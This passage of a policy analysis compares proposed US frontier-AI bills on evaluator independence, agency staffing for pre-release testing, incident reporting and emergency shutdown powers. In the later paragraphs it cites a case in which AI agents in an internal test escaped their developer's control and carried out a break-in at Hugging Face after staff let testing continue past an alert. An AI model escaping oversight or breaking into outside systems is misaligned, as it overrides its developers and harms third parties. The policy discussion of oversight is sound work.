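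Anthropic's draft lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive for bias, but an evaluator may still want the company to hire it again. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using government staff, who could also act faster in an emergency because they would already know the model. But evaluators embedded in a company may grow sympathetic to the people they work beside or hope for jobs there, so the government would need to rotate them and limit where they could work next.

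### Too few staff, and too little time

The effectiveness of a requirement to test models before release depends on the capacity of the agency that does the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a proposal that relies on CAISI, which would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

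The agency's staff needn't be enormous. If each of five companies released a model every two months and each review took ten people one month, the agency would need about 25 full-time evaluators for reviews alone. It would need many more to test internal models or keep evaluators inside every company. The workload would also be uneven, because companies often release competing models within days of each other.

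Staff shortages would have opposite effects under different bills. MONITOR requires approval before release, so an overworked agency would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Under section 8 of the July FRONTIER text, an agency that couldn't finish its case in 45 days would have to let the model return. Private evaluators would ease the shortage, but their independence would again be a problem.

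Verification organisations could also give officials earlier warning. Under the July text, an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. After a serious incident, the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. These rules would help officials act sooner only if someone recognised the danger. OpenAI's staff failed to do so when they let their test continue after an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

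Section 8 might not have helped even if officials had known about the alert. The agents were escaping their developer's control, but officials would also have needed to show a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Kill Switch Act's graduated orders might suit such a case better, because officials could slow a system down before they had grounds to shut it off. The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in but describe the bill as dealing with "deployed" models. OpenAI's models were in an internal test, so the bill would need to define "deployed" broadly to cover them.

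The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators in place before companies use a model internally, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or in January 2029 if Congress passed it in July 2027. The commerce secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, so for the first year and a half officials could stop a model without the new evaluators to help them decide which one. Congress could shorten that gap by funding CAISI's staff and requiring incident reports from the start, since neither depends on finished safety standards.
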